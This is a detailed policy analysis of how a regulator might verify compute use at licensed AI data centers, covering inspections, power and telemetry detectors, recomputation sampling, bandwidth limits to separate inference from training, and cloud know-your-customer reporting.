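Validated end users must report every six months on their customers and how those customers used the computing power. Of the existing requirements, this one carries over best to safety regulation, but a safety regulator would want the reports far more often. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 1,000 H100s could finish about 15 forbidden runs in six months.

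## How inspectors would check a licensed facility

An operator could also file a false report, so a safety regulator would need ways to check independently what the chips did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors at a known data center have to confirm both that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else.

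*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include cameras, and only three include rerunning declared work. A very large site could finish a forbidden run in under half an hour, so inspectors would need instruments and records that cover all the time between visits.

| Layer | What it can show | What it can't show | Intrusiveness | Today's hardware |
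|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, checking cables | How many chips there are and which could train together | What they compute | Physical access, but no code or data | Works now |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Which model or data | Low, if the operator can vet the sensors | Sensors fit existing sites, but the methods are experimental |
| Network taps | Data entering, leaving or moving around the site | Work that never crosses a tapped cable | High, unless inspectors see only hashes | Easiest on outside links; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
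| Operator's logs | What the operator claims to have run | Whether the claim is true | Moderate | Works now |
| On-chip certificates | Which code and data ran | Work on chips without the feature | Low in principle | Limited and probably insecure |
| Recomputed samples | Whether declared work gives the declared results | Work missing from the records | High, since it needs the model, code and data | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |

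### Counting chips and tracing cables

Inspectors could start counting chips right away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech approach in which international inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A site with a million H100-equivalents in the form of GB200s would have about 5,500 racks and nearly 400,000 GPUs. A team could walk past every rack, but would probably open only a sample and compare the serial numbers inside with the declared register.

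Baker and colleagues borrow several practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms and piping, and they read their monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision. In a data center, inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, since either would make the power readings wrong.

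Inspectors could tell from the cables which chips could work together on a large training run. Some proposals would also restrict the links so that chips could run a trained model but not train one efficiently. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, so inspectors would also have to check the connections that leave the building.

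Inspectors could also interview staff. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's employees, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project of that size would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. Interviews need no new technology, but they could fail if only a small, loyal group knew about the violation. That group could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

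### Measuring power

Training produces a regular pattern of power use that a meter can detect. In each step, the chips draw more power while computing and less while exchanging results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference lacks this regular pattern because the server keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's main supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a site's power draw and used an algorithm that tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one worked well, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute observations,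 but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, this method also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to get the same result.

These results are encouraging for large, long runs. But in the simulation, the run the alarm must detect uses 90 percent of the AI power. Several small training runs continue in the background whether or not the large one is present, so the alarm must not go off for small runs alone. At a site with a million H100s, though, a run on just 1 percent of the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Kimpson and colleagues also found that other machines with a similar power cycle can set off the alarm.

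Sensors on individual chips can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, a classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that the classifier's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent against one form of disguised training. A second test, which looks for the moment when a model's parameters change, raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

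Kimpson's monitor learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

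That is a good record for one GPU, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before they investigated. The monitor also depends on a recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can run some known training as a test, but this exposes only some failures. Kimpson used a small model on one chip and didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector.

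Inspectors might need a sensor for every AI chip to get precise totals. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would mean making and installing millions of devices worldwide, although one per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the longer-term problem that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge.

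### Tapping the network and reading the logs

A network tap records some or all of the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps on every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps would record a hash of each request and answer. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. A separate secure cluster could later replay the requests and check that the declared model gives the same answers. The taps can't directly stop secret training inside the building, but they would make it harder to get the finished model out.

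Tapping the links between chips would let inspectors see more of the work the chips are doing. The hardware for the fastest links is often proprietary or in the same package as the AI chip, so Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to require a hardware redesign. Inspectors also couldn't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

Logs are much easier to obtain because GPUs already record power use, memory use and activity, and software can read these counters with almost no overhead. Kimpson and colleagues report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the disguised workloads that were hardest to identify.

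The greater weakness of logs is that the operator controls the machines that produce them. Gargiulo notes that an operator can fake the readings or replay old ones, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes the trusted data available from current GPUs as limited. Inspectors should therefore test logs as they would the operator's other declarations.

### Security features inside the chips

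Logs would be more credible if the chips signed them in a way the operator couldn't forge. This would require secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the hardware where even the machine's owner can't read the data. Together they could produce a certificate for each model, confirming which code and data were used to make it. Baker and colleagues report that developers have built and published a limited version of this.

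Such certificates could give inspectors the most precise picture of any method while keeping the contents secret. But today's chips probably can't protect them against a determined government. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

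In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that good remote controls would take two to five years, but Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about an add-on device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This secure processor attaches to an AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In November 2024, they thought developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

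Much of the research published in 2026 still proposes checks that don't rely on trusting the chips. Gargiulo and Kimpson measure electric current from outside the chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses protected hardware only to recheck small pieces of a computation, partly because that hardware has limited capacity. The chips' owner runs the rest as usual and supplies hashes of the intermediate results.

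### Recomputing a sample of the work

The most direct way to test a declaration is to repeat some of the work. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the operator of a training run saves the code, the data in the order they were used, and copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors pick a pair of neighboring checkpoints at random. A trusted cluster starts from the earlier one, repeats the training in between, and compares the result with the later one. To check inference, the cluster reruns a random sample of requests.

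A training run that the operator never recorded can't turn up in a sample of the records. Inspectors could avoid this problem by sampling chip-hours instead. They would pick a chip and an hour at random, and the operator would have to produce a record of what that chip was doing. Suppose that a share *f* of all chip-hours have a false or missing record, and inspectors check *n* of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

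1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. One forbidden run of that size would use about 4 percent of the site's chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors who check 74 chip-hours would have a 95 percent chance of finding part of the run, and checking 113 would raise the chance to 99 percent.

The same run is harder to find at a larger site because it uses a smaller share of the chips. At a site with a million H100s, inspectors would need about 7,500 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If each check repeated one chip-hour of work, a trusted cluster of 16 H100s could complete them in about 20 days. Repeating a piece of a large training run would take more computation, since many chips work on it together.

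The arithmetic holds only if the sampling is fair:

- Inspectors need their own count of the chips and hours, or the operator could leave the forbidden ones off the list.
- The operator has to hand over hashes of the records before the draw, so that nobody can rewrite a record after learning that inspectors will check it.
- The draw must cover the whole month evenly, and neither side may predict or influence it.
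- A missing record has to count as a failure.
- Each check must recognize a false record. If it does so only half the time, inspectors at the smaller site need 149 checks instead of 74.

An honest operator can also fail a check, because GPUs sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation. If 1 percent of honest records failed this way, 74 checks would more likely than not produce at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues think engineers can control this randomness for inference with little overhead. For training, the few existing experiments suggest the randomness is small compared with the errors that cheating would cause.

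Researchers take deliberate forgery more seriously. An operator might create records that pass the test even though the work never happened, or join parts of different runs into one false history. Possible defenses include making the operator start from verifiably random settings, randomly shuffling the training data, and applying tests that need little computation to every part of the record. Researchers have tested these defenses only to a limited extent.

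Even a correct result doesn't prove that the chip needed the whole hour to produce it. Inspectors therefore also have to ask whether the declared work adds up to the time available. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and one version of it uses a simple formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

The efficiency is the hard part to estimate, because AI chips can run at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak speed, depending on the work. If the operator with 10,000 H100s is honest and its chips achieve 45 percent, but inspectors assume 50 percent, its declared work would account for only 90 percent of the month's chip-hours. The missing 720,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and inspectors couldn't use the formula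 to distinguish this operator from a cheater.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. They say that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves much less room for error. To enforce it at a very large site, inspectors would probably need both recomputation and precise sensors on individual chips. Otherwise the regulator would have to accept a higher ceiling or smaller sites.

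If the checks remain inconclusive, the draft agreement would have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because a single site has few points where power can be cut, but they do not consider legal and commercial obstacles.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Recomputation requires an operator to put its most valuable secrets, including its models and code, within reach of people who may work for a rival government. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the two sides share control of the trusted cluster. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, so they could trust the result. The operator would guard the rooms that house the computers and control what leaves, so it could limit what inspectors learn to little more than whether a check passed or failed.

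Sensors and taps raise a similar concern because they could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Both sides would have to agree on a simple, open design. The operator could then take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had added anything.

These arrangements may reassure the operator, but much of the data on a cloud provider's chips belongs to its customers. In the United States, those customers could object in court, and Lu (2025) sets out their case in *Compute Monitoring*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, and they sell confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. A rule that made providers inspect this data would break their promises of privacy to customers, and might require them to build new tools to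 bypass their own encryption.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, as they could if they locked a briefcase. A cloud provider is a private company, but courts may treat it as a government agent if the law compels it to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for child sexual abuse material, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. A provider that had to inspect its customers' training data would have a much weaker argument that it was not a government agent.

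Her other argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, so an order to write decryption software might force a provider to express a view of privacy that it rejects. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail in court because it would expose every customer to find a few dangerous projects. She also sees a problem with asking providers to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, because that is an opinion rather than a plain fact.

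Neither argument is settled law. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption can't create a right to privacy, because it resembles translating a text into another language. Courts disagree about whether customers give up protection when they accept a provider's terms of service. The best-known dispute over forcing a company to write code, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended without a full ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

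Lu proposes collecting less information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. She expects courts to treat the amount of computing power a customer buys, and the provider's usage logs, the same way. A requirement to report such facts would probably satisfy the First Amendment too. She concedes that regulators would learn less from this information.

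Counting chips or metering the main power supply should be similarly safe legally, because neither reveals what any one customer is doing. Sensors on individual chips are a harder case, since they can reveal what kind of work a customer is running. Customers might cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court treated thermal imaging of a house as a search. But that decision rested mainly on the special protection of the home, so it may not help a company that rents 10,000 GPUs.

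Confidential computing currently hides work from inspectors for the most part, because they can't rerun a job that neither they nor the provider can read. It could give regulators more information without exposing the data if the chip certified what kind of work it had done. A regulator could allow encrypted work only on chips that can do this, but the customer's privacy and the inspectors' evidence would then both depend on the security of those chips.

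## How inference at scale would be allowed

Inspectors would have less to check if a licensed facility could run AI models for the public but couldn't train a large one. Today's chips can do both, but several proposals try to separate the two uses. The most developed proposal would do so through the cables between the chips.

### Why a popular service needs thousands of chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter the model uses, called an active parameter. Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

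Suppose a service runs a model with 100 billion active parameters and handles a trillion tokens a day, counting both the prompts it reads and the answers it writes. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a day's work is 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The number of H100s it needs is:

chips = FLOP per day ÷ (86,400 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. At 30 percent utilization, the service needs about 7,800 H100s. This estimate leaves out the extra computation that long documents require and assumes constant demand. If traffic in the busiest hour were twice the average, the owner would need about 15,600 chips, many of which would be idle at night.

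DeepSeek's own service offers a check on the 30 percent. It runs on H800s, which are similar to H100s but have slower links inside each server to comply with US export rules. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the speed of each GPU, leaving out prompt text that the service had already processed and stored. The other rows follow by arithmetic:

| | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
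|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Share of rated 16-bit speed | 30% | 14% |
| GPUs for a trillion tokens a day, DeepSeek's model | 2,900 | 6,300 |
| GPUs for a trillion tokens a day, 100 billion active parameters | 7,800 | 17,000 |

So 30 percent is realistic for reading but optimistic for writing, and a real service with the larger model would need between 7,800 and 17,000 chips. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory for each one. Serving many users together reduces the fetching per user. But even with 64 users at once, *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates for a similar DeepSeek model that memory speed limits writing, while arithmetic limits reading.

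### The same fleet as a training cluster

Training runs the same forward pass as inference, then a backward pass that calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's errors, and then an update that changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference.

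A chip that can do the forward pass quickly can generally do the backward pass quickly too. At 40 percent utilization, 7,800 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, in under four days, and 17,000 would pass it in under two. The operator of a less efficient service can justify having more chips, which could then train a forbidden model faster.

DeepSeek has shown that a much smaller cluster can exceed the proposed ceiling. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, a run that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a steady pace, the cluster would have crossed the ceiling after about 19 days. The example fleet is nearly four times as large, but it would use only about 0.5% of Colossus 2.

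A large public AI service doesn't need all its chips to work together, because it runs many copies of a model, each on its own small group of chips, and copies answering different people don't need to exchange data. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, while its example of training a model that size uses 8,000 racks.

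### Lists of approved models

A regulator could allow each facility to run only the models on an approved list. Inspectors would regenerate a sample of answers to check that the operator had used one of those models.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to do this with less access to the operator's secrets. Inspectors would see the code of an approved service once and record its power use and network traffic, then check the chips against that recording, much as Kimpson's monitor does. They wouldn't need to see customers' prompts, because a model produces much the same sensor readings whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. The method suits large services because most of their chips probably run a few popular models.

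Inspectors would have to review the code again for every new type of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and have limited contact with their home country, so that they don't leak what they learn. Scher and Thiergart also don't know how much the recording would change if an operator moved the same model from a group of 128 chips to a group of 16. If it changed a lot, routine adjustments would set off alarms.

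A list of approved models also works only as well as the checks on what operators run. An operator could run approved models on 90 percent of its chips and use the rest for training, so some proposals would make training physically difficult.

### Slower links between groups of chips

In the most common way to train on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each step, the groups exchange a correction for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Groups that only answer questions receive and send text.

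Sending tokens takes far less bandwidth than exchanging a model's parameters. Seventeen bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 128,000, so a trillion tokens a day comes to about 200 megabits a second for the whole fleet. But exchanging 100 billion 16-bit parameters once takes about 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second, the limit in the draft treaty's definition of a cluster. If those 100 billion were only the parameters the model used for each token, and that share were as small as DeepSeek-V3's, the model would have about 1.8 trillion in total, and exchanging them all once would take 19 minutes.

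Scher and Thiergart worked out a possible bandwidth limit using Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with H100s in groups of 128. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. They estimate that the same group would need only 85 kilobytes a second to take in text at full speed during inference, about 1.5 million times less.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting connections between groups of chips to one megabit a second, while links inside each group stay as fast as before. At that speed, loading Llama would take 75 days, so a physical switch would open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. A metal enclosure around each group would block hidden radios, since even a link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough to join a training run. Inspectors could verify all of this with visits and cameras, without seeing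 any code. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on bandwidth or delays between chips. One of the five, the draft treaty, would let its technical body impose such limits at any declared site.

### How well the separation holds

Some training methods need far less communication. In one called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for many steps between exchanges. In its developers' test, groups that exchanged every 500 steps matched ordinary training, but the model had only 150 million parameters. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, groups that exchanged every 125 steps did slightly worse. Other researchers compressed the corrections 117-fold without harming the result, although they were fine-tuning a model, not training one from scratch.

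Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could combine the two methods and reduce communication 10,000-fold. Training Llama would then require about 13 megabytes a second per group, roughly 100 times their suggested limit. A link of 25 gigabits a second could easily carry this. If the groups exchanged parameters only every 100 steps, or about every 10 minutes, a delay of 64 seconds would slow the run by at most a tenth.

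A developer evading the limit could also split the model's layers among the groups and pass along intermediate results instead of corrections. Scher and Thiergart calculate that their limit would hold such a training run to 12.5 tokens a second, or about 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million tokens a second. The margin is wide even with compression, but it is based on methods from 2023 and 2024, and they expect that regulators would have to revise the limit as methods improve.

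The limit may also be too strict for honest services. If the fleet in the example were divided into groups of 128, each group would need about 3.2 megabits a second, because the fleet's model uses less computation per token than Llama and so processes text faster. Compressing the text would probably solve that. Images and video are harder, and Scher and Thiergart accept that some facilities might have to stop generating them.

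A bigger problem is that some services split the work on a single answer between units. DeepSeek processes prompts on units of 32 GPUs and generates answers on units of 144. Each prompt unit has to send its key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the prompt, to an answer unit. This cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token in the model that *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyzes. At the rate DeepSeek processes prompts, each prompt unit would send about 72 gigabits a second. Under a strict limit, DeepSeek would have to put both kinds of unit in one group or redesign its service.

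Groups can't be very small either, because large models have to be split across many closely linked chips. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on eight H100s at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek's units span several servers, each with eight GPUs and eight network cards rated at 400 gigabits a second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). These are the same fast links that training uses, and a group that has them can train a model by itself:

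| Largest group with fast links | Time to train to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 2.5 years |
| 128 H100s | 229 days |
| 144 H100s | 203 days |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack (182 H100-equivalents) | 161 days |
| 7,800 H100s | 3.8 days |

Slow links would therefore give inspectors at the example site more than seven months to catch a forbidden run, instead of four days, if the groups really couldn't cooperate. The inspections described in the previous section would still be needed, but they would be much more useful. The time available would shrink as manufacturers put more computing power into each rack, and a government that decided to leave the agreement could undo the limit by reconnecting the cables.

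### Chips designed for inference

A more permanent solution would be chips that can run a model but can't practically train one. Companies already make chips that do inference especially well, but Scher and Thiergart say they generally don't try to make the chips bad at training. Some inference chips lack the operations for the backward pass, but a skilled team might approximate those operations or do them on other chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inference-only chips would work better against companies under domestic law than against governments.

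Slowing the chips alone wouldn't be enough. The ratio of arithmetic capacity to memory speed in Nvidia's H20 is about an eighth of the H100's, which suits the H20 to generating answers. But any fleet that processes a trillion tokens a day with the example model has to perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If it could train at that rate, it would reach the ceiling in five days. Slower arithmetic removes the capacity that an inefficient service leaves idle, but not the capacity it uses. The draft treaty allows limits on FLOP/s, memory speed and numerical precision, but only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such limits on FLOP/s or precision.

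New chips would also take at least two years to develop and test, Scher and Thiergart estimate, and factories would then have to make enough to replace a substantial share of the chips in use. Until then, a regulator would have to deal with millions of chips that can do both training and inference.

### Recognizing training as it happens

If the hardware allows both uses, a regulator has to detect the prohibited one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the problem of classifying chip activity when a customer tries to disguise it. Researchers have made progress since then.

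The largest test so far is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read nine of the GPU's built-in counters, such as power draw and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Then they spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining their detector against them. When the disguise spread training over several GPUs, the detector caught it at least 99.6 percent of the time, even if it had never seen that particular disguise, partly because traffic between the chips revealed the training. Hiding training was easier on a single GPU, especially for someone who had studied the detector.

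Rahman and Tajdari are optimistic about detecting training because it takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. A cheat can spread that energy out or train less, but can't avoid using it. Their detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings in which no training took place. At that rate, a fleet of 7,800 chips would produce about 240 false alarms every 30 seconds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that customers could declare what they are running, which would give a detector something to compare its readings with.

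The four disguises that Gargiulo tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the fleet in the example would need between 5 and 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP instead of just under four. That would give inspectors a little more time, but a determined government would probably accept the delay.

### Reinforcement learning

All these methods rely on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model generates many attempts at a problem, which is ordinary inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

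How much of the computation it takes depends mainly on how many attempts the developer throws away. If the model writes *k* tokens for every token that the developer uses for training, then:

inference share of FLOP = 2*k* ÷ (2*k* + 6)

Inference accounts for 25 percent of the computation if the developer trains on every token the model generates, and 77 percent if it keeps one token in ten. Its share of chip time is higher because generating tokens uses the chips less efficiently than training does. At DeepSeek's utilization rates of 14 percent for generation and 40 percent for training, inference would take about half of the chip time in the first case and nine-tenths in the second.

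These calculations use assumed values, and the mix at a real company could be quite different. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* noted in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that it was unclear how much such models would change the way developers divide their computing power.

Slow links would do little to stop this kind of training. Most groups of chips in the fleet could generate attempts and send them as text to one group that updates the model. They would occasionally need new parameters, which they could receive over the fast connection that Scher and Thiergart propose opening every 48 hours. Using parameters up to two days old would probably make the training less efficient, but it might still work.

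Much would then depend on how a regulator counts FLOP. The draft treaty prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. A group of 128 H100s doing only the updates would reach that limit in about 23 days. If the written attempts count too, the whole fleet would reach it in half a day. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, which suggests that the attempts count. But an inspector would have to distinguish the attempts from answers to customers, and the chips do the same work for both.

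The approved-model list could help inspectors detect reinforcement learning that checks on the chips would miss. In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the attempts at each task keeps changing, so its answers would gradually stop matching the ones inspectors got by rerunning the same prompts on the approved version.

The list of approved models wouldn't stop an operator from having an approved model, itself unchanged, write solutions to millions of problems and then using them to train a different model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing such data could one day take most of the computation in developing a model. Most of the computation would then take place at the licensed facility, within the terms of its licence, and the forbidden training elsewhere might be small enough to hide.

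The published tests of detectors don't settle how serious the problem is. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs included no reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo recorded only fine-tuning. In the closest comparison, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing it with 2 to 20 times as much inference. Their earlier detector caught this and a similar disguise only about half the time. An improved version caught them 87 to 100 percent of the time, without having seen the particular disguise before. That is encouraging for detecting the chips that do the updates, but it doesn't show whether a detector would catch the chips that only generate text.

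### Limits on inference itself

Scher and colleagues leave inference mostly unrestricted, and they admit that this depends on how capable the permitted models are. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a regulator would have to control inference as well. The same is true of models that could do much of the work of AI research. In August 2025, they thought existing models didn't obviously have that ability. The case for unlimited inference depends on that judgment, which is now more than a year old.

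Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), another of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would also cap how many operations per second a single AI system may perform. This cap addresses a danger that training limits do not address, since a permitted model could become more capable or do far more work if its owner gave it more computing power.

A single system is hard to define. The fleet in the example performs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If it is divided into groups of 128 chips, each running its own copy of the model, it becomes 61 systems with about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. But if the owner set all the copies to work on one research project, they would arguably be one system again, since they could coordinate through text messages, which even the slowest links can carry. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need to know what the copies were working on, so they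 would have to read content that most other checks are meant to leave private.

A regulator could limit the size of the models instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could show it wasn't running very large models by keeping its chips in groups of four, with slow links between the groups. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't fit even at 8 bits per parameter. Such a group would also need about 20 years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. But the public would lose access to the best models available today. Inspectors would also have to monitor how the operator used the memory, because a small model processing a long document can use as much as a large model processing a short one.

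Any limit on inference also requires the regulator to know where every copy of the model is. Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping a model's parameters inside a few very secure data centers from the start, although security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to build. A cap on the large sites would not affect models that anyone can already download, because users could run them on fewer than 16 H100s, outside any licensed facility.

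## US reporting rules for cloud customers

A regulator also needs to know who is using the chips, whether a licence limits training or inference. If a customer or a reseller's customer starts a forbidden run, the data center's records have to identify that customer. Banks have a similar duty, called know-your-customer (KYC), to identify their customers and those customers' owners.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Federal agencies would need enough expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it. The United States would also have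 to persuade other countries to join, or customers could rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim accept that KYC won't address every AI risk.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

A provider needs a good deal of information just to send bills and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim wrote with Egan and other colleagues in 2024, sets out what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it:

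| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
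| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | No | Not applicable |

The identity records are the easiest to fake. For customers who want a very large cluster, Heim and colleagues suggest the enhanced due diligence that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. Few customers rent on that scale, so the extra work should be manageable.

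Billing records are much more reliable because the provider allocates the chips itself. The provider can also use them to calculate the most training a customer could have done. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, even at full 8-bit speed, and so can't reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for the same period could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at half that speed. The provider can't tell from an invoice whether the customer trained anything, but can use invoices to identify which customers to ask.

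The network layout narrows the search further, because a provider knows which machines can communicate with each other and therefore which could take part in the same training run. Two thousand chips in one fast cluster suggest training more strongly than the same number scattered across several sites.

A customer could still split a training run among several providers. It might train for two weeks with one, then copy the unfinished model to another and continue there, so that neither provider saw the total computation. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer using 40,000 chips at once stands out in the first week. Providers would also have to keep their records in a common format so that a regulator could add up a customer's computation across them.

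These reporting rules help little when a company uses its own chips. Heim and colleagues insist that the rules must cover internal use, because otherwise a large developer could escape them by declaring that it has no customers. Meta would then be reporting on itself at its Prometheus site, for example, so a regulator would need the independent checks described earlier.

### Four roles for providers

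Heim and colleagues think a provider could serve a regulator as a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer.

A securer protects the building, the network and the models stored there. Providers already do this well enough to stop most opportunistic thieves if customers also secure their own systems, but almost certainly not well enough to stop a hostile government. A record keeper stores information about customers and how they use the chips, which a regulator could request after an incident. This is the easiest role because providers already do most of it.

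A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably identify large training runs and estimate their size with the data they have. Providers couldn't confirm which training data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually let them confirm these things without that access.

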